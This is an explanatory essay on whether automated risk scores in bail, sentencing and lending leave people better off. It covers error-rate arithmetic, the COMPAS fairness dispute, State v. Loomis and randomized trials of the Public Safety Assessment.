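# Whether automated scoring of people in criminal justice and consumer lending can improve their well-being

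## How people are scored, and how to tell whether they end up better off

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date, attack a partner or fail to repay a loan. It is based on data about that person and records of past cases. Judges consult risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and police forces, parole boards and lenders use their own versions. A score can come from complex software or a one-page form.

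Automated scoring is common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found over 60% of Americans lived in places that used risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. Of the roughly 350 financial firms that answered a survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling.

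Supporters of scoring argue that better forecasts let courts jail fewer people without increasing crime, or let lenders approve borrowers whom a cruder rule would refuse. Critics answer that the forecasts are often wrong and that the errors may harm some groups more than others. Both sides are making claims about what happens to people after they are scored, and accurate forecasts alone don't show whether those people end up better off.

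### Building a score

A developer starts by choosing an outcome that some institution already records, such as a new arrest, a missed hearing or a loan ninety days overdue. The developer then collects past cases, each with its known outcome and the facts available at the time of the decision, such as age, prior convictions or existing debts. Finally, the developer fits a formula that uses those facts to estimate the probability of that outcome.

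In most court tools the formula is short. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives each fact x a weight b and sets

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of the event. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, found that most tools now in use rest on older statistics of this kind. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail score used across the United States, has nine factors. Its developers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression and then rounded the odds ratios (the amount by which each factor multiplies the odds of the event) to whole numbers. What the court gets is a points table.

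Machine learning lets the data determine more of the formula. A program tries many versions on past cases, including ones with curves and combinations that nobody specified in advance, and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. In crime risk assessment, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working example, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. It used a random forest, a method that pools the results of many decision trees. They suggest that machine learning is rare in this field because court tools use only a handful of facts, so there may be few complicated patterns to find, and because machine-learning models are harder to explain.

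Most EU banks use methods such as regression, decision trees and neural networks, and credit scoring is a growing use of them, according to the European Banking Authority's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence, which draws on its spring 2024 survey.

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the score at which the recommendation changes from release to bail or from approval to refusal. The institution can then act on the result automatically or pass it to a person, who may override it. Courts leave the decision to a judge. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) describe a South African lender whose scoring model screened out the weakest applicants and made recommendations on the rest, leaving those decisions to branch staff. At the 13 banks that ECB Banking Supervision (2025) consulted, people still made most credit decisions with the model's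 help, though some small retail loans were handled automatically. ECB Banking Supervision warns against generalizing from these banks. Human review is vulnerable to automation bias, which the British law-reform charity JUSTICE (2025) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated processes over human judgment.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a court uses an automated tool to score 100 defendants and releases them all. The tool flags 40 as high risk. Police later rearrest 30 of the 100, but the tool had flagged only some of those 30.

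| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rated as low risk | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The base rate, meaning the share of the group in which the predicted event occurs, is 30%. Seventy people stayed free of arrest, and the tool had flagged 20 of them, so its false positive rate is 20/70, or 29%. Police rearrested the other 30, and the tool had rated 10 of them low risk, so its false negative rate is 10/30, or 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people for whom the predicted event occurs, is 20/40, or 50%. People often confuse this figure with the false positive rate. A defendant who hears "29% false positives" may think that 29% of flagged people were not rearrested, when in this example half were not.

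Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well the tool works, because the tool is right about 70 people out of 100 and a rule that never flags anyone is right just as often.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the court raises it until the tool flags only 20 people, of whom police rearrest 13, the false positive rate falls to 10% but the false negative rate rises to 57%. Statistics can't determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad it is to jail someone harmless compared with releasing someone who offends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the threshold as a normative choice.

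Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") to compare tools without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who does the predicted thing scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A tool that sorted the 100 defendants into only the three grades created by these two thresholds would have an AUC of about 0.72, counting ties as half. That is near the top of the range for real bail tools, since a systematic review of six of them, summarized by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The invented table is therefore a fair picture of the best tools in American courts, including the 20 people it flags who would not have done what was predicted.

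A score is calibrated across groups if it corresponds to the same actual rate of the event in every group, so that a "6" means the same risk for men and women, or for Black and white defendants. When base rates differ between groups, a calibrated score will generally have unequal false positive and false negative rates. This conflict between calibration and equal error rates is central to the dispute over the COMPAS score in Florida.

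### What the records leave out

All of these measures treat the recorded outcome as the true one, but it is often a proxy outcome, something a developer can count in place of what matters. A bail court wants to predict crime, for example, but the data record arrests. Many crimes never come to police attention, and arrests depend partly on where officers patrol, so two people who behave identically in differently policed neighbourhoods can end up with different records. The distortion is hard to detect because the same faulty records are used to train and test the tool. Missed court dates are a sounder target because they do not depend on police resources.

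Lending models usually predict default, which measures the lender's loss. A borrower can therefore count as a success in the data after skipping meals to repay on time, or as a failure after defaulting on a loan that let them keep their job.

There are also outcomes that nobody can observe. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) gives the two standard examples. A court learns whether a defendant would return without committing another crime only if it releases that defendant, and a lender learns whether an applicant would default only if it grants the loan. This is called the selective labels problem. If judges have jailed people for reasons the data do not contain, such as a threat made in the courtroom, then released defendants with the same file are a misleading guide to how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

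Lenders commonly use "reject inference", which makes educated guesses about the missing outcomes of refused applicants by reweighting or extrapolating from approved ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions. Chen and colleagues instead use disagreement between decision-makers, since an applicant refused by one loan officer might have got a loan from another.

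The most direct remedy is to approve some rejected applicants and see whether they repay. The South African lender did this in 2004. Its officers sorted rejected new applicants into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer randomly selected 325 of the 787 marginal ones for approval. The officers funded 172 of them (53%). Borrowers repaid 71.5% of these loans in full, compared with 76.4% of loans to new applicants approved in the ordinary way. Karlan and Zinman estimate that the extra loans made money, though less than the ordinary ones. The officers had been turning away applicants not very different from those they accepted. The labels are still incomplete, because the officers chose which of the 325 to fund.

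A related difficulty is that decisions change outcomes. Many prediction methods treat decisions and outcomes as independent, a mistake that *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) identifies in work on algorithmic decision support. For example, a defendant who kept a court date because of a reminder call looks the same in next year's training data as one who would have appeared without it.

### From a forecast to a better outcome

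A score can improve people's lives only if the prediction is informative, the prediction changes the decision, the decision changes what happens, and what happens is good for people. Liu and colleagues collect examples from outside courts and banks where one of these conditions fails.

Some predictions are weak. A widely used hospital model for sepsis missed 67% of the patients who had it, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Other tools may predict well but not change decisions. In a large pilot study, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers to programmes but mostly ignored its suggestions. Similarly, in one laboratory experiment on crime prediction that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants changed their forecast in 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

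A warning is also of little use without an effective response. Wisconsin scored school pupils for their risk of dropping out, and an observational study suggested that this had little or no effect on their outcomes. At Georgia State University, advisers acted on warnings from a data-driven system, and graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. The two programs differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the contrast is consistent with Liu and colleagues' repeated point that knowing who is at high risk is different from knowing whom an action would help. If a defendant is likely to miss court because they can't afford the bus fare, paying it would get them there with far less harm than jailing them.

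Testing whether a score leaves people better off requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. That alternative, which may be a judge's unaided discretion or a crude list of priority categories, is seldom ideal either. Before-and-after figures can mislead because institutions tend to adopt scores alongside other reforms. New Jersey began using a bail score in 2017 and also nearly eliminated cash bail, so any fall in detention has at least two possible causes. A randomized trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which cases get the score. Where nobody has run one, researchers look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule causes similar people to be treated differently.

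### What counts as better off, and for whom

Studies usually measure days in jail, new arrests, earnings and debts because these appear in administrative records. Measuring subjective well-being, meaning how people rate their own lives and moods, requires a survey with questions on topics such as depression and life satisfaction. Researchers asked such questions in South Africa and, later, in a randomized trial of phone-based loans in Nigeria.

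When a study measures many outcomes, some will improve by luck, so Karlan and Zinman combined theirs into an index. They coded each outcome so that higher meant better, subtracted the average of the control group (the applicants whom the computer left rejected), divided by the standard deviation, and averaged the results with equal weights. Six to twelve months after applying for loans at 200% annual interest, people in the group marked for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to be working than the control group, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to report hunger. The overall index was 0.07 standard deviations higher, but mental health was 0.15 lower, a result on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Only about half of the group marked for approval got a loan, so the effects on actual borrowers would be roughly double. Equal weighting is a convention,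 and different weights would change how much a gain in employment offsets worse mental health.

The effects on people other than the person scored should count too. Victims are harmed when someone is wrongly released. Borrowers who repay may cover the losses from those who do not. More than half of the people in pretrial detention are parents of children under 18, according to *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021).

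Pretrial detention shows how these interests conflict. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used the near-random assignment of cases to bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami. Some judges detain more people than others, so comparing defendants assigned to strict and lenient judges isolates the effect of detention, at least for people about whom judges disagree. A score is probably also most likely to change the outcome for these people. Detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang think that jail weakens defendants' position in plea bargaining. As for the public's interests, their 2016 working paper found that detention reduced missed court dates and crime before trial but had no detectable effect on future crime.

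The estimated effect of detention on employment is large but uncertain. Three to four years after the bail hearing, detention had lowered the chance of formal employment by an estimated 9.4 percentage points, a quarter of the average among detained defendants. The standard error is 5.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 2. Dobbie and Yang also estimate a lifetime loss of $29,000 in earnings and benefits per detained person. That figure assumes the yearly loss never shrinks, and its largest component, $948 a year in earnings, is smaller than its standard error. The effect on convictions is stronger evidence that needless detention does lasting harm.

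A US government programme offers a clean test of how being refused credit affects people. It lends to households with uninsured damage from natural disasters, and its rules set a cutoff at debt payments of 40% of income. The programme approved about 80% of applicants just below the cutoff and about 60% of those just above it. Collier, Hartley and colleagues (2024), in *Credit When You Need It*, used that gap to compare otherwise similar families. Those who got a loan because of the cutoff were 61% less likely to have filed for bankruptcy by three years after the disaster. Missed payments on other debts fell first, by 33% at around one year, which suggests that refusal had let unpaid bills build up.

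These were long-term loans, at an average of 2.7% interest, to people facing a sudden large bill. Payday loans, which are short and expensive, can have the opposite effect. Collier and colleagues cite research in which payday loans greatly increased defaults on borrowers' other debts. Approval helps borrowers only if the loan itself does, and a credit score doesn't measure whether it will.

A bad credit record may also hurt people's employment and earnings. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) used a natural experiment and found that one more year of negative credit information reduced employment by 3 percentage points and earnings by $1,000. But in the US, *Bad Credit, No Problem?* found a precisely estimated zero effect on jobs and earnings when old bankruptcies dropped off people's credit reports, even though their credit scores and borrowing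 rose. This may be because US employers have many other ways to screen applicants.

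## COMPAS in Florida: different errors for Black and white defendants

The best-known dispute about unequal errors concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of risk scores from Northpointe, now Equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire. The software then scored them from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing a new offence, committing a violent offence and missing court. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Broward used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

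COMPAS collects 137 items of information. Defendants say, for example, whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of their friends take illegal drugs and how often they got into fights at school. No question is about race. Most of the answers may not affect the risk score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) cites a statement by Equivant that its pretrial formula uses only six inputs and that the other items measure a person's needs. Equivant keeps the formula secret, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review attempts to reconstruct it, which suggest that it is close to a weighted sum.

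### ProPublica's findings and Northpointe's reply

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of the Broward scores. *Machine Bias* began with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a few juvenile misdemeanours, had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter, and scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted some tools, and scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Two hand-picked cases are weak evidence about a scoring system, but the journalists had also used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014.

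ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. It counted a defendant as reoffending if they were arrested for any new felony or misdemeanour within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Its error rates cover 7,214 defendants of all races and treat every medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

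| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (rearrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrest rate among those rated low | 35% | 29% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have had a medium or high score. The gap in false positive rates is proportionally larger (16% against 5%) if only scores of 8 to 10 count as "high risk", a stricter threshold than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. Criminal history explains only part of the gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones,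 and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. It mainly argued that a medium or high score meant about a 60% chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants alike, so a judge who relied on it would not be misled about either group. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended COMPAS on similar grounds after checking that each score corresponded to similar rearrest rates in both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this. If anything, Black defendants had slightly higher rearrest rates than white defendants with the same rating, so by this test the scores slightly understated Black defendants' risk.

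ProPublica answered that the scores look different to a defendant than to a judge, because defendants suffer the consequences of a wrong label. Its reply also mistakenly described 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. The correct figure is 37% (805 of the 2,174 who had medium or high scores), compared with 41% for white defendants. The 45% is the share of Black defendants who were not rearrested but had such scores (805 of 1,795). COMPAS therefore looks slightly more favorable to Black defendants than to white defendants on the first measure, but much less favorable on the second.

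Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in how ProPublica handled people with less than two years of follow-up: it kept those who had been rearrested and dropped those who had not. This left too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. The false positive rate is unaffected, because it is calculated only from people who were not rearrested. The false negative rate hardly changes either, provided that the extra reoffenders had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders. But correcting the error lowers the positive predictive value for all defendants together from 61% to roughly 52%. The racial gap in error rates therefore remains, but a medium or high score predicts rearrest less reliably than either side had assumed.

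### Why both sides were right

Chouldechova showed that the gap follows from simple arithmetic. Take a group of N defendants with base rate p. Of the N × p people who will be rearrested, the tool flags a share of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who will not be rearrested gives the false positive rate, FPR:

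FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for each of two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Rearrested, flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Rearrested, rated low | 20 | 12 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 20 | 12 |
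| Not rearrested, rated low | 30 | 58 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged. Group A has more correct flags, so at the same PPV it also has more wrong ones, and they are spread over fewer people who would not reoffend.

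The developer could lower Group A's false positive rate to 17% without changing the PPV, but the tool would then miss about 37 of the group's 50 reoffenders instead of 20. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants in Broward the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants would raise their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities, with no threshold. A scoring method can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction. The first condition is calibration, in the strict sense that in each group a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of doing the predicted thing. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people who do the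 predicted thing have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people who do not.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Broward had neither. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS ranked a randomly chosen pair of defendants correctly by risk only about 64% of the time. The theorem applies to any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's, so going back to human judgment would not remove the conflict.

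### Which measure should count

The argument for equal error rates is that a Black defendant who would not have reoffended has done nothing to deserve a greater chance of jail than a white defendant who also would not have reoffended. Chouldechova analyzed a simple policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a medium or high score had meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants in Broward who were not rearrested would have served about six days more on average than their white counterparts. The argument reverses when a high score brings help, because a false positive may then be a benefit. Some federal probation scores, for example, are meant to direct people to services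 that reduce their risk.

The argument for calibration is that without it, a judge would have good reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that COMPAS was not calibrated by sex in Broward County, where women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. A judge who took the scores at face value would therefore have jailed some women while releasing more dangerous men. Taking sex into account would allow the county to detain fewer people, particularly women, with no loss of public safety.

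Yet a calibrated score can still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse nearly all applicants from mostly Black areas, including those whose income and credit history make them good risks. Calibration is therefore a minimum requirement, and does not guarantee that the developer used the information that would have shown a particular person to be low-risk.

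Corbett-Davies and Goel would judge a system by whether it holds everyone to the same standard of risk. If detaining a person does society c units of harm and preventing a violent crime does b units of good, detention is worthwhile when the person's risk exceeds c/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should therefore set the threshold at 25% for everybody. Error rates will then differ between groups whenever their risks are distributed differently. If many people in one group have a 40% risk, the rule will produce many false positives there, because six in ten of those people would not commit a violent crime. The same rule will produce hardly any in a group where nearly everyone has a 10% risk. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, whereas discrimination means changing the threshold for a group. Economists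 call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Using the Broward data on violent rearrests, Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated what equal false positive rates would require. Instead of detaining everyone with a risk of at least 25%, the county would have to detain white defendants at 17% and Black defendants only at 31%. (The paper gives these two figures the other way round, but its explanation that white defendants would face too strict a threshold fits only this order.) Some white defendants would go to jail unnecessarily. Because most violence happens between people who know each other, any violence by the additional Black defendants released would mostly harm people in Black neighbourhoods. The county could also equalise the rates by making its predictions for Black defendants less accurate, lowering their AUC from 0.76 to 0.57, which is close to guessing.

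They also describe how the false positive rate for Black defendants could fall while Black residents are made worse off. Suppose police start arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and judges release all of them as low risk. The number of harmless people jailed stays the same, but the number of harmless people arrested goes up, so the false positive rate falls.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further, arguing that equality of false positive rates does not measure fairness, so it does not need to be traded off against calibration. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) offers a compromise, treating a gap in error rates as evidence of unfairness only when it is larger than the difference in base rates can justify.

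The arithmetic shows that a gap in false positive rates is poor evidence of a biased formula, but the gap is still harmful. Under a common threshold, Black defendants are still more likely to be detained needlessly, and the lost jobs and guilty pleas that follow from detention are just as damaging when the formula is unbiased. Corbett-Davies and Goel partly allow for this, accepting that a society might set different thresholds if detention does more damage to some people, such as single parents. They object to using equal error rates as a substitute for that judgment. The county could also reduce the harm to both groups by jailing fewer of the people it flags, without changing the formula.

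### If arrests are a biased record of crime

Each of these positions relies on rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. If police catch Black offenders more often than white offenders, some white defendants counted as not reoffending did commit new crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel call such errors perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, and their preferred rule depends on good estimates of risk.

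*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the possibility that Black and white defendants in Broward actually reoffended at the same rate. If they did, about 12% of the white defendants, or 294 people, would be reoffenders whom police never caught. The effect on the error rates would depend on those people's scores.

Suppose the 294 white defendants assumed to have reoffended without being rearrested had the same mix of scores as those who were rearrested. On ProPublica's totals, the white false positive rate would then drop from 23% to 16%, further below the Black rate of 45%. White defendants with a medium or high score would have a 77% chance of reoffending, compared with 63% for Black defendants, so Northpointe's defence would fail too. If all 294 had low scores instead, the white false positive rate would rise to 29%,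 but the false negative rate would reach 60%, and 47% of white defendants with low scores would have reoffended, compared with 35% of Black ones. Fogliato and colleagues found that the true disparities would be larger than the observed ones under most assumptions about the hidden reoffenders, and that no assumption could make both error rates equal at ProPublica's threshold.

This undermines the common view that the gap is merely a by-product of unequal base rates. How much it matters depends on the bias in arrests, which varies by crime and could run in either direction. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The evidence on violent crime is mixed. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research in which the racial make-up of people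 arrested for violent crimes matched victims' descriptions of offenders, and *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites several analyses in which police arrested Black violent offenders at lower rates than white ones.

Biased enforcement of minor offences can't fully explain the gap, because ProPublica found a similar one in the separate COMPAS score for violence, which is tested only against arrests for violent crimes. The false positive rates for that score were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white ones. It was also a very weak predictor, as only 20% of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

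The most recent reanalysis, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), supports the critics. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai applied methods for separating cause from correlation to the ProPublica data. They found racial bias in the records, and more of it in the predictions of models fitted to those records. They argue that forcing such a model to treat the groups more equally need not make it worse at predicting crime, because it loses accuracy only at predicting biased arrests. This is a good reply to anyone who judges fairness adjustments only by how well the model predicts rearrests. It is harder to show that the adjusted model predicts actual offending better because, as they point out, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes.

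### COMPAS against lay people and a two-variable model

Even a perfectly fair score is of little use if a judge learns nothing new from it. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They recruited people online with no expertise in criminal justice and asked them to predict whether 1,000 Broward defendants would be rearrested within two years. Participants read short descriptions that gave each defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, but not their race. Individually, they were correct about 62% of the time. The majority view of the 20 people who read each description was correct 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same defendants.

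They also fitted a logistic regression with only two variables, age and number of previous convictions, which was right 67% of the time. The other items on the questionnaire apparently didn't make predictions more accurate. The lay forecasters did not know anyone's race, but their errors were unequal in the same way as COMPAS's, with false positive rates of 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. Given unequal base rates, this gap would be expected from any forecaster of middling accuracy. In Broward, even a model based on age alone produces a racial gap in errors as large as COMPAS's, because Black defendants are younger on average.

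Defenders of risk scores objected to the comparison with people. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018) argued that the experiment had "loaded the deck" in favour of the participants, who saw only a few relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they were right. Judges have to find the relevant facts in a crowded file and seldom learn what became of the people they released or jailed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in later experiments, people who got no feedback predicted considerably worse. Statistical models also did better than Dressel and Farid's participants when the task was to estimate probabilities rather than answer yes or no.

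These replies weaken the claim that untrained people can match COMPAS in practice, but they don't weaken the result for the two-variable model. That result is more useful to a court because any defendant can check a formula with only two inputs.

### A secret formula at sentencing

Defendants in Wisconsin could not check how COMPAS calculated their scores because its formula was a trade secret. In 2013 prosecutors there charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it improperly took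 his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate his score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. The court also accepted that distinguishing men from women can make a score more accurate, which benefits defendants as well. As Corbett-Davies and Goel note, Loomis had challenged the use of sex only on due process grounds, so the court did not decide whether it violates equal protection. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

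The Wisconsin court ruled that a judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a score must also include a warning to the judge that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data and that some studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

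A warning of this kind gives a judge a reason to doubt the score but no way to tell how much to discount it. A defendant can find out that the software has the wrong age on file, but not whether it gives too much weight to being young. Researchers also have trouble checking the weights. The published guide to COMPAS suggests that the score changes with age in a straight line, but the Florida scores follow a curve. An analyst who assumes a straight line can mistake an effect of age for an effect of race.

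Equivant still supplies COMPAS to American courts, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe it as widely used. Their 2026 study uses records that ProPublica released a decade earlier, covering Broward defendants scored in 2013 and 2014.

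## The Public Safety Assessment: randomized trials of a bail score

Unlike COMPAS, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a published point system, so a defence lawyer can work out a client's score by hand from the criminal record. Courts in several places have agreed to show judges the score in only a random half of cases, so that researchers can compare what happened to defendants in the two halves.

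### From nine facts to a recommendation

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the development of the PSA, which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges who decide on release soon after an arrest. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) lists the nine facts the score uses, which do not include race or sex. They are the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison.

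These facts produce two scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6, one for missing court and one for "new criminal activity", which generally means a new arrest. A separate yes-or-no flag marks a raised risk of violent crime. Every jurisdiction calculates the scores the same way, but each writes its own Decision Making Framework, which combines them with local law, policy and resources to produce a recommendation on bail and supervision. The same score can therefore lead to different recommendations in two counties. Judges are free to ignore the recommendation.

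The PSA predicts behaviour only moderately well. According to APPR's *PSA Research*, its AUC in one validation study was 0.61 for a new arrest, 0.66 for a new violent arrest, and slightly lower for missing court. An AUC of 0.61 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but APPR, which supports courts that use the tool, considers the two arrest figures typical of bail scores. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, by the University of New Mexico's Institute for Social Research, describes the county's earlier results more positively, as "fair to good".

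### Dane County: different decisions, same outcomes

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner sees people shortly after their arrest and either releases them on a "signature bond", which requires no payment, or sets cash bail, which they must deposit before release. The county was worried about racial disparities and began looking for a risk score in the 2010s. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of hearings.

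Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarized the results after two years of follow-up. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. The change is easy to see among people who scored 5 for new criminal activity:

| Decision at a score of 5 | PSA not available | PSA available |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
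| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

Outcomes hardly changed. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. The trial probably covered about 4,700 cases, so it can't rule out that the PSA raised or lowered new criminal activity by two or three percentage points, but it makes a large benefit very unlikely.

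Jail time stayed the same partly because the judge set cash bail about as often with the PSA (26% of cases) as without it (25%), according to interim data from the trial. The tool led to more bail demands for high scorers and fewer for low scorers, but it didn't reduce the number of people who had to pay. Danser and colleagues conclude that the tool did no harm. That is fair for the outcomes they measured, but having to find $500 for bail, with no gain in public safety, may still have harmed some high scorers.

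They offer two explanations for the null result and call both best guesses. The first is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores.

The second is that bail made little difference to how people behaved. Danser and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if they had to pay cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way whichever the commissioner chose.

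If the second explanation is right, it matters more, because better prediction could not fix the problem. At a score of 5, the PSA moved 13 people in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If cash bail deterred 5% of those 13 from misconduct, it would prevent misconduct by fewer than one person in 100, too few for the trial to detect. A perfect forecast would help only if it identified the people whom cash bail would deter, which the PSA is not designed to do.

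This doesn't contradict the evidence from Philadelphia and Miami that detention reduces missed court dates and crime before trial. Cash bail doesn't always lead to detention, because some people pay it and go home. Since the PSA didn't change the number of days people spent in jail, it could not have prevented crime by keeping more people locked up.

The trial's design also has a weakness, because the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. The judge might have learned from the tool which records to worry about and applied that in the half of the hearings without it, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reworked the Dane data to simulate several judges and test how such biases could change the estimated effect on decisions.

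### Whether the PSA made the judge more accurate

A score could improve a judge's decisions even if crime rates are similar in the two halves of a trial, for instance if the judge spared more harmless people from cash bail without releasing anyone dangerous. To check, researchers have to count the judge's errors, but the selective labels problem makes this difficult. When the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved on a signature bond.

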